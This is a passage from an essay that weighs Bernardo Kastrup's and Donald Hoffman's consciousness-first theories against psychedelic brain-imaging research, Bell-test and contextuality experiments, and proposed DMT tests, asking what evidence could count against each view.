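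Kastrup replies that some studies have measured reduced brain activity directly, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons and doesn't depend on blood flow. *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* describes an MEG study of 15 men in which psilocybin weakened the brain's rhythms across a wide range of frequencies.

But a weaker rhythm can also mean that neurons are firing out of step. A single neuron's magnetic field is too small to detect, so MEG measures the combined field of many neurons. Suppose 10,000 neurons each contribute a wave of size 1. If the waves rise and fall together, their total size is 10,000. If their timing is random, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically about 100, the square root of 10,000. A wave's power is proportional to the square of its size, so the measured power falls by a factor of 10,000 even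 though every neuron is as active as before. The researchers in the MEG study called their finding desynchronisation, and their computer model linked it to cells that had become easier to excite.

### Connections between regions

Most later studies haven't measured the total amount of activity. Beneš, Páleníček and Horáček (2025) reviewed 71 studies in *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*. Only 15 of them looked at how strongly brain areas respond during a task. Most of the others examined how activity in different regions varies together (functional connectivity) or how varied the activity is across the whole brain. The general finding is that networks that are usually distinct become less so.

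The largest analysis so far, *An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function* (2026), combined 11 sets of scans from 267 people who had taken psilocybin, LSD, mescaline, DMT or ayahuasca (a brew that contains DMT). The data included the BOLD scans from 2012. The clearest change was stronger coupling between networks involved in abstract thought and those involved in the senses and movement. Many earlier studies had also reported that activity within individual networks becomes less coordinated, but here the evidence for that was weak and varied from drug to drug.

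This coupling may not explain why thoughts turn into visions. When Zirkel and colleagues simulated a whole brain, longer-lasting blood flow alone created false increases in connectivity. *Exploring psychedelic-assisted therapy in the treatment of functional seizures*, a 2024 review, adds that some of the network changes also occur with drugs that aren't psychedelic, and that researchers haven't reliably matched these changes to what people feel. Doubts about blood flow therefore weaken some of the physicalists' favourite findings as well as Kastrup's.

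### The argument in Scientific American

Six researchers, including Carhart-Harris and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, replied to Kelly and Kastrup's 2018 essay in Scientific American's *What psychedelic research can, and cannot, tell us about consciousness* (2018). They denied that reduced brain activity was a reliable finding. When Carhart-Harris's team tested LSD, blood flow rose slightly in the visual cortex and didn't fall anywhere.

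Kastrup (2018), in *The fix is worse than the problem*, answered that the LSD study had also found widespread decreases with MEG and had called MEG more reliable than blood flow. He was right that the reply left this out. But if blood flow is unreliable, so is the 2012 finding, and the MEG decreases are decreases in rhythm. He also listed four studies that he said had repeated the main 2012 results. One is the LSD study, and another is the MEG study in which the cells seemed easier to excite.

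When a sleeper dreams of clenching a hand, scanners detect a burst of brain activity. Kelly and Kastrup reasonably asked why a psychedelic vision, which is far more vivid, would come with less activity. Seth replied that dreams and psychedelic states differ and that the overall level of activity is too crude a measure. A more direct answer comes from an ayahuasca study covered in Beneš and colleagues' review. When people who had taken the brew imagined scenes with their eyes closed, their primary visual cortex was as active as when their eyes were open. The burst of activity in the dream studies was also local and tied to the content of the dream, and psychedelic visions seem to come with the same kind of activity.

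The two sides also disagreed about signal diversity. Seth and his colleagues had measured it by recording brain signals with MEG and applying the kind of algorithm that compresses computer files. The more varied a signal is, the less it compresses. Signals are less diverse in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in normal waking life. Under LSD, psilocybin or ketamine, they were more diverse, the first time anyone had seen this measure exceed the normal waking level.

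Kelly and Kastrup objected that the increase was tiny, whereas the change in experience was enormous. The researchers answered that statistical significance and effect size matter, not raw magnitude. Kastrup rightly replied that significance shows only that a difference is real. But his own comparison needs a common scale for experiences and brain signals, and there isn't one. A small change can also explain a large effect, as when changing a single word in a telegram ruins someone's life.

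His other, better objection is that pure noise is the hardest signal to compress, yet psychedelic experiences are often highly structured and meaningful. Diversity therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the researchers agreed. Seth has worked on measures that also capture how coherent a signal is, but he says they haven't yet been very robust with real data.

The researchers called their results "entirely irrelevant" to the choice between materialism and its rivals. Kastrup found this inconsistent, since they also hoped to explain experience in terms of the brain. Seth later explained that he adopts physicalism as a working assumption and is agnostic about whether it is true. He thinks such studies could count against a theory only if it held that brains and experiences are unrelated. That is nearly right, since Kastrup and physicalists expect the same ordinary findings. But if someone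 had a rich experience while their brain was completely inactive, that would be strong evidence against physicalism.

### Fainting, injury and near-death reports

Some people believe this has already happened. Kelly and Kastrup mention cases in which awareness seems to expand when the brain is impaired. Kelly has also argued that near-death experiences challenge physicalism, a claim Seth rejects. Wahbeh and colleagues go further and refer to verified cases of people who could still think even though disease had largely destroyed the relevant parts of their brains.

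These reports are much weaker evidence than the imaging studies. Someone who faints, or whose heart stops, can describe the experience only after waking up. The experience may have occurred while the brain was failing or recovering, and a few seconds of dreaming can seem much longer. To show that it occurred while the brain was inactive, researchers would need a recording of brain activity and a way to time the experience. For example, the patient might accurately describe something that happened in the room during that period and that they couldn't have heard or guessed.

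In the cases of injury and disease, part of the brain still works. If an injury destroys an area that normally restrains others, the others may become more active. It is remarkable when a patient with severe dementia speaks clearly for an hour, but the simplest conclusion is that the disease had blocked some abilities without destroying them. Wahbeh and colleagues work at the Institute of Noetic Sciences, which investigates psychic phenomena, and in their article they treat perceiving the future as equally well documented. Readers who doubt that claim have reason to want the original case records before accepting the others.

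### Less activity, more experience

Even if psilocybin does reduce the brain's total activity, that is compatible with physicalism. Many neurons inhibit others, so a drug that excites inhibitory cells, or cells that drive them, can lower the total while freeing the cells they don't reach to become more active. *Restructuring consciousness*, a 2015 article, attributes the decreases under psilocybin to the drug exciting cells in a deep layer of the cortex whose main effect is to inhibit other cells.

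Carhart-Harris and colleagues also used the image of the reducing valve. They suggested that the hub regions normally constrain thought and perception, and do so less when they are less active. In their version, one part of the brain holds back other parts. This accounts for the same decreases as Kastrup's version, but the extra experiences come from the person's own memory, imagination and senses instead of from a universal consciousness. The two versions could be told apart if people on psilocybin regularly gained information that their brains had no ordinary way of getting, but the imaging studies didn't test for that.

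Physicalists also have no reason to equate the richness of experience with the amount of brain activity. An all-white television screen gives off more light than one showing a night scene, but there is less to see on it. During some epileptic seizures, huge numbers of neurons fire together and the person loses consciousness.

"Less active" doesn't imply "less rich", because a cell can provide more information when it is less active. Suppose a cell is either on or off at each moment. If it is on 90% of the time, an observer can usually guess its state, so each observation provides about 0.47 bits of information on average. If it is on only half the time, each observation provides 1 bit, more than twice as much. Real neurons are silent most of the time, so for them less firing often means less information, and the example doesn't show what psilocybin does.

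Kastrup could object, with some justification, that physicalists are now free to explain any result. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that found over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and a survey in which only 15% of experiments challenged a theory. With so many theories available, some physicalist can always say that a result was to be expected.

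### What would count against Kastrup

Kastrup's theory has the same problem, and it is easiest to see if one puts the main cases next to each other.

| State | Brain activity | Reported experience | What Kastrup can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaming of a clenched hand | Rises in the matching area | Vivid | The activity is what the dream looks like |
| Psilocybin, in the 2012 study | Falls in hub regions | Richer than usual | The boundary has become porous |
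| General anaesthesia | Falls widely | None | The person can't report or remember it |

Kastrup has an explanation whether experience increases with brain activity, increases without a rise in activity, or seems to vanish. Anaesthesia is the hardest case for him. If reducing brain activity opens the boundary between an individual mind and the wider consciousness, one might expect surgical patients to have the most expansive experiences, but most report none. Kastrup can argue that patients forget their experiences, but he then has to explain why people remember psilocybin experiences so well.

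If recordings from individual neurons showed that psilocybin leaves the brain as active as before, Kastrup would lose his best evidence, but he could keep his theory by going back to saying that the activity is what the experience looks like. To make a prediction that could fail, he would have to say in advance which brain activity is the appearance of dissociation and which is the appearance of ordinary experience. He could then predict that reducing the first kind, by any safe method that leaves the person able to form memories, will widen experience. A physicalist who believes that some brain activity restricts experience might predict the same thing, so success wouldn't show that Kastrup was right. But if researchers reduced that activity and people noticed nothing unusual, he would have been wrong about what dissociation looks like.

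## Quantum physics and the question of testability

Kastrup and Hoffman also appeal to quantum physics, where measurements are far more exact than brain scans. Kastrup argues that quantum experiments show that physical properties don't exist before someone observes them, which is very hard to reconcile with physicalism. Hoffman and colleagues say the experiments are consistent with their claim that a particle has no position or momentum when nobody perceives it.

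### A Bell test in numbers

Suppose a source emits pairs of photons, sending one of each pair to Alice in London and the other to Bob in Sydney. Each sets a polarising filter to some angle and records whether the photon passes. For suitably prepared pairs, quantum theory predicts that Alice and Bob always get the same result when their filters are at the same angle. The natural explanation is that the photons left the source with matching instructions for every angle. Einstein thought something like this was true and that quantum theory had left it out. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test the idea.

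In the usual version, Alice and Bob each choose at random between two angles, 0° or 45° for Alice and 22.5° or 67.5° for Bob. The correlation for a pair of angles is the share of matching results minus the share of mismatches, so it is 1 if the results always match and −1 if they never do. One then subtracts the correlation for Alice's 0° and Bob's 67.5° from the sum of the other three.

If the photons carry instructions, the total can't exceed 2. A total of 4 would require matches for the first three pairs of angles and a mismatch for the last. But if Alice's answer at 0° matches Bob's at 22.5°, which matches Alice's at 45°, which matches Bob's at 67.5°, then Alice's answer at 0° must also match Bob's at 67.5°. The best possible total is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

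In quantum theory, the correlation is the cosine of twice the difference between the angles:

| Alice | Bob | Correlation | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 22.5° | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 45° | 22.5° | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 45° | 67.5° | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 0° | 67.5° | −0.707 | 0.707 |

The total is about 2.83, and quantum theory allows nothing higher.

The limit of 2 still applies if photons respond randomly at the filters. Each random response would amount to picking one set of instructions at random, and an average of totals that never exceed 2 can't exceed 2. So a theory also fails if it gives photons only probabilities but nothing Alice does can affect Bob's photon. Kastrup presents the experiments as evidence against definite properties, but giving up definite properties isn't enough to explain the results.

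### What the experiments rule out

Alain Aspect's experiments in the early 1980s exceeded the limit with particles 12 metres apart, and a Geneva team did so over more than 10 kilometres in 1998. Sceptics could still suppose that a signal had passed between the detectors, or that the detected photons weren't typical of the rest. In 2015 physicists in Delft closed both loopholes at once. They used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart, finished each measurement before light could travel between them, and counted every trial. Their total was 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. With only 245 trials, a theory that obeys the limit would have had about a 4% chance of producing a total at least that high. Teams in Vienna and Boulder soon obtained much stronger statistics with photons. In 2023 a Zurich team measured 2.075 with superconducting circuits, with an uncertainty of only 0.003.

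These results show that at least one of three assumptions is false:

1. Nothing Alice does can affect Bob's result faster than light.
2. Whatever determines the results is independent of the angles that Alice and Bob choose.
3. Each measurement has a single outcome.

Few physicists reject the second assumption. In a 2018 experiment, light from distant quasars determined the measurement settings, so anything that correlated the settings with the particles would have had to act more than seven billion years ago.

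Kastrup also relies on contextuality. A result is contextual if it depends on which other measurements someone makes at the same time. The physicists Asher Peres and David Mermin found nine measurements on a pair of particles that fit into a grid of three rows and three columns. Each measurement gives 1 or −1, and the three in any row or column can be made together. Quantum theory predicts that the results in each row and in each of the first two columns multiply to 1, but that those in the third column multiply to −1.

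Nobody can fill in such a grid beforehand, because the rows require the product of all nine numbers to be 1, but the columns require it to be −1. The particles therefore can't have nine fixed values that measurements reveal regardless of which measurements are made together. Experiments agree with the quantum predictions.

### Theories that survive

Physicists have several accounts of what happens between measurements that fit all these results, and none of the following gives consciousness a special role.

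| Theory | What exists before a measurement | How it accounts for a total above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bohmian mechanics | Particles with definite positions and a wave that guides them | Alice's setting can affect Bob's particle at once |
| Many worlds | One quantum state that contains every possibility | Every outcome happens, each in its own branch |
| Collapse theories | A quantum state that sometimes collapses at random, especially in large objects | A collapse affects both particles at once |
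| Relational quantum mechanics | Properties that one physical system has relative to another | Alice's and Bob's results have no shared description until the two interact |

In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, so the theory is a counterexample to the claim that they can't have them when nobody is looking. Other properties, such as spin, depend on the measuring apparatus, which makes the theory consistent with contextuality. Kastrup objects that the theory's instant influences between distant particles conflict with special relativity. Nobody could use these influences to send a message, but the theory seems to need a universal "now", which relativity doesn't provide. The objection has some force against Bohmian mechanics, but much less against the many-worlds interpretation, which has no such influences.

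Kastrup also objects that hidden properties that spread across space are arbitrary, because they produce no predictions beyond those of standard quantum theory. If that is a good reason to reject a theory, it is also a reason to reject his, since he keeps the equations of physics and expects their predictions to stay the same.

### From measurement to mind

An electron may have no definite spin before a measurement and still not be a thought, just as a spinning coin doesn't yet show heads or tails but is still made of metal. Alice's result depends on the measurement as a whole, which needn't involve anyone's experience. In one of the experiments Kastrup cites, which an Innsbruck team carried out in 1998, "Alice" and "Bob" were automatic devices. The experiment gives no reason to think that their records became definite only when a person read them, although Kastrup can still claim this.

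Kastrup offers an argument for the missing step in Voices of VR's *Universal Mind & Quantum Mechanics*, a 2018 interview. He starts from the relational theory of the physicist Carlo Rovelli and argues roughly as follows:

1. Physical things have properties only relative to an observer.
2. If the observer is a physical thing, its properties exist only relative to another observer, and so on without end.
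3. Rovelli describes a quantum system by the information an observer has about it. Information requires something with distinguishable states, and by the first step that can't ultimately be a physical system.
4. So something that isn't physical must lie beneath the physical world. Kastrup proposes that it is mental.

Rovelli himself counts any physical system as an observer and leaves the philosophy to others. He compares his view to Galileo's discovery that velocity is relative. A train passenger can be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and be still relative to the seat, and nobody concludes from this that something must have an absolute velocity. The endless series in the second step may be harmless too.

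Kastrup could answer that the passenger and the track have other properties besides velocity. If everything about them were relative, it would be hard to say what stood in these relations. This is a good point, but quantum physics doesn't show that whatever has a nature of its own is mental. It could be something nobody has thought of, and Kastrup has to go back to the hard problem to argue for mind.

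Kastrup's own theory also has to account for the Bell tests. If the thoughts of universal consciousness are definite before Alice and Bob measure anything, and determine what the two will see, then the thoughts are hidden variables. Since Alice and Bob choose their settings freely, the thoughts must link distant events in a way that breaks the first assumption. Kastrup can accept this because he doesn't think universal consciousness is in space, but he would then be proposing the kind of hidden background he calls arbitrary when a physicalist proposes it. If the thoughts aren't definite before the measurements either, calling them thoughts doesn't help explain the results.

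### Hoffman's hidden variables

Hoffman describes his theory as a hidden-variable theory. In *Consciousness And Its Spacetime Headset*, he gives three reasons why Bell's theorem doesn't rule it out: conscious agents exist prior to space and so aren't local, each observer is a different measurement context, and the theorem concerns only deterministic hidden variables, whereas agents behave probabilistically.

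Hoffman's first reason is sound as far as it goes, since a theory without locality can exceed 2. His second confuses rejecting the independence of the settings with saying that different observers see different parts of a Markov chain. Escaping Bell's limit by rejecting independence would require a link between the hidden states and the angles Alice and Bob are about to choose, and the difference between observers doesn't provide one. His last reason is mistaken, because random local theories can't exceed 2 either.

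But Hoffman has to explain why the total stops at 2.83. In 1994 Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich showed that correlations could reach 4, the arithmetical maximum, without letting anyone send a message faster than light. Hoffman conjectures that entanglement appears when two observers see separate parts of one larger chain. To test this, he could specify the chain, represent the choice of angles in it and calculate the total. Getting 2.83 from rules he hadn't chosen for that purpose would be impressive. A total of 3, or a way for Alice to send Bob instant messages, would show that he had the wrong chain.

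### What the theories predict

The table lists the main candidates for a prediction, including some from earlier sections.

| Candidate | Do rivals expect it too? | State of testing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell totals above 2, and contextuality (both) | Yes, all the theories in the previous table do | Confirmed |
| Reducing the brain activity that marks dissociation widens experience (Kastrup) | Some physicalists do | No clear test, because Kastrup hasn't specified the activity in advance |
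| Computers never have minds of their own (Kastrup) | Physicalists who think only living things have experience do | No agreed test |
| Consciousness doesn't end when the body dies (Kastrup) | Many dualists do | No agreed test |
| A Markov matrix reproduces the momentum of quarks and gluons in the proton (Hoffman) | Physicists already have the measurements and a theory of the forces involved | Computer runs under way in 2024, with no published match |
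| Markov chains yield every decorated permutation that describes a real particle process (Hoffman) | No, but this is a mathematical claim | The 2023 rule fails for a basic case |
| People on the drug DMT can obtain hidden information from the beings they meet (Hoffman) | People who believe in telepathy or spirits might | Proposed in 2026, with no reported result |

Kastrup keeps the existing equations of physics, so none of his entries is a new prediction about physics. Hoffman is more ambitious, but the test he has described most fully uses a matrix with many adjustable probabilities to match measurements that physicists have already made. To predict something in advance, he would have to fix the matrix first and then calculate a result nobody has measured.

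By December 2026 Hoffman's group had published no such number. The Trace Institute's draft whitepaper lists predictions beyond current physics among its goals. Hoffman told Nautilus in June 2026 that he expected to have publishable answers within a year or two on how the physical world arises. He also called his mathematical conjectures theorems "we must prove, or we're wrong". That standard is strict, but several of the conjectures are still too vague to disprove, and proving them would show only that the mathematics of agents contains the mathematics of known physics.

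*Traces of Consciousness* sets a more definite standard, stating that the theory is false or at best incomplete if even one physical decorated permutation can't be found in the dynamics of conscious agents. The rule published in 2023 already fails this test because it can't produce the permutation for the white-dot diagram. Hoffman and his colleagues can replace the rule, but then they need to say how much of the theory must survive unchanged for the test to mean anything.

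### Messages through DMT

Hoffman's other proposed tests involve DMT, a psychedelic that often produces vivid encounters with beings who seem intelligent and independent. He and the neurobiologist Andrew Gallimore suggest that some of these beings are conscious agents the human interface normally hides. The effects of a dose usually last only a few minutes, but a controlled infusion can extend the state to an hour, long enough for an experiment.

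The Debrief's *DMT Users Have Described Encounters with Non-Human Intelligences for Decades* describes two of the tests. In one, a computer in a sealed room displays blue or yellow at random, and a person on DMT tries to learn the colour from a being. In the other, two isolated people on DMT try to pass a random word through a being they both meet.

These are the clearest experimental predictions in Hoffman's programme. Someone guessing the colour would be right half the time and would get at least 15 out of 20 right only about 2% of the time. If people on DMT regularly did much better, in several laboratories and under strict controls, most physicalists would be astonished. They would first check whether the participants could have learned the colour in some ordinary way. If they found none, they would have to accept that information was reaching the brain by an unknown route.

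Even so, success wouldn't show that Hoffman was right. People could receive the word by telepathy, without any being passing it on, and a dualist could say that the beings were spirits. The experiments don't depend on Markov matrices. A stronger test would use the theory to calculate how often people should succeed, or which information they could obtain.

Failure would be easier to explain away, because the researchers acknowledge that they can't count on the beings to cooperate. A run of wrong guesses might mean only that the beings weren't interested. The Trace Institute's *Traces of the Other* promises predictions that could falsify the hypothesis, but they could do so only if Hoffman and Gallimore stated in advance how many failures would persuade them it was false.

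Gallimore already sees evidence in the strangeness of DMT worlds. He compares a brain that suddenly constructs them to a five-year-old who suddenly speaks an unfamiliar language fluently. But speakers of the language could check what the child said, and nobody has yet checked a DMT world against anything outside the person's mind. Until someone does, hallucination is the more cautious explanation, and the researchers also treat it as the default.

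### Explaining a specific experience

Hoffman says there are trillions of possible experiences and complains that physicalists haven't explained any of them. He compares this to a theory of particle physics that can't explain any specific particle interaction.

He is right that nobody can deduce the taste of mint from a description of neurons. But researchers can explain and predict a good deal about when experiences occur and how they resemble one another. People have three kinds of colour receptor, so two mixtures of light that have the same effect on each kind will look the same even if their wavelengths differ. No natural light excites only the receptors for medium wavelengths, because the other receptors respond to those wavelengths too. In 2025 researchers in California used lasers to target these receptors one by one, and five people saw a blue-green more saturated than any natural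 colour. Researchers had good reason to expect a colour outside the normal range from the theory of colour vision, although they couldn't use it to work out what that colour would be like.

Hoffman hasn't explained any specific experience in either sense. His matrices work equally well for any set of experiences, and he hasn't derived the probabilities needed to predict when someone will taste mint. Predicting brain activity from experience is one of the Trace Institute's open questions.

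Hoffman can reply, as he does about his other assumptions, that every theory has to start with some assumptions. But a physicalist can also take it as a basic fact that a certain brain process is the taste of mint. Hoffman would find that fact mysterious, just as a physicalist finds it mysterious that agents experience tastes. Hoffman also acknowledges that theories starting from consciousness have so far not derived any part of spacetime.

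### Judging theories that share their data

Kastrup doesn't think an ontology, a theory of what exists, should have to predict as well as physics does. He distinguishes what nature is from how it behaves, which the equations of physics describe. Physicalism is also a view about what nature is, so it makes no predictions of its own either. A chemist who becomes an idealist can run the same experiments and expect the same results.

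This defence is largely right. Many good questions in philosophy have no experimental answer, and it would be unfair to call idealism unscientific for a feature it shares with physicalism. But Kastrup can't use this defence and also claim that experiments have refuted physicalism. In the same interview he says that quantum mechanics has refuted the view that physical things exist independently of observation, and that experiments can't decide between the interpretations of quantum mechanics. Only the second claim is correct, since some of these interpretations include a physical world that exists unobserved.

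The choice between ontologies then has to rest on their coherence and on how much they explain, not on how strange they seem. Schwitzgebel argues in *Consciousness, cosmology, and the collapse of common sense* that every serious theory of mind and reality is bizarre in some way, and that people may never be able to find out which is true. For example, physicalists have to accept that a suitable arrangement of atoms can fall in love, and idealists that a galaxy is what mental activity looks like.

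Kastrup claims that idealism explains more than its rivals, and one of his examples is how well mathematics describes nature. The physicist Eugene Wigner called this a miracle, since mathematicians develop much of mathematics by thought alone. Kastrup says we should expect it if nature is mental and follows the same basic patterns as human thought. But quantum physics is a poor illustration of such harmony, because its results surprised nearly everyone and physicists accepted them because experiments left little choice. Kastrup also attributes nature's regularity to universal consciousness lacking the history that shaped human minds, and this difference makes the supposed likeness between nature and human thought harder to rely on.

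### Evidence that would matter

An experiment on quantum collapse could weaken Kastrup's case. Collapse theories predict that ordinary matter gives off tiny amounts of heat or radiation, whether or not anyone is watching. Physicists have looked for these effects and ruled out some versions of the theories. If they found an effect that matched one of the remaining versions, they would have good evidence that quantum states become definite without an observer. Kastrup could still be an idealist, but he would lose his argument from quantum physics.

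Kastrup's claim that living observers stand outside the quantum chain could also be tested in principle. Physicists have put molecules of thousands of atoms into a superposition, a state that combines different possible positions. If they did the same with a living amoeba, which Kastrup thinks has experiences, the natural conclusion would be that living things aren't exempt. He could answer that the amoeba has a definite position from its own point of view, but then the exemption would no longer predict anything. It is harder to think of a result in physics that would favour him over every rival, because he expects the same measurements as they do.

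Hoffman could gain strong support by correctly predicting the mass of a neutrino. Physicists know that neutrinos have mass but haven't measured the individual masses. *Traces of Consciousness* notes that some two-state chains have an entropy rate, his proposed counterpart of mass, that is close to zero but never exactly zero, and compares them to neutrinos. If Hoffman fixed his rules using other particles and then published a neutrino mass that measurements later confirmed, even his critics would have to take the mathematics seriously, though they could still deny that the states of his chains are experiences. Repeated failure to recover known particles, or to get 2.83 in a Bell test, would be a good reason to abandon the mathematics, although someone could still believe that the world consists of minds.

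The best result for physicalism would be a theory that let researchers work out what an unfamiliar experience is like before anyone had it. The laser experiment comes closer to this than anything in Hoffman's mathematics, but people still had to see the new colour to learn what it looked like.
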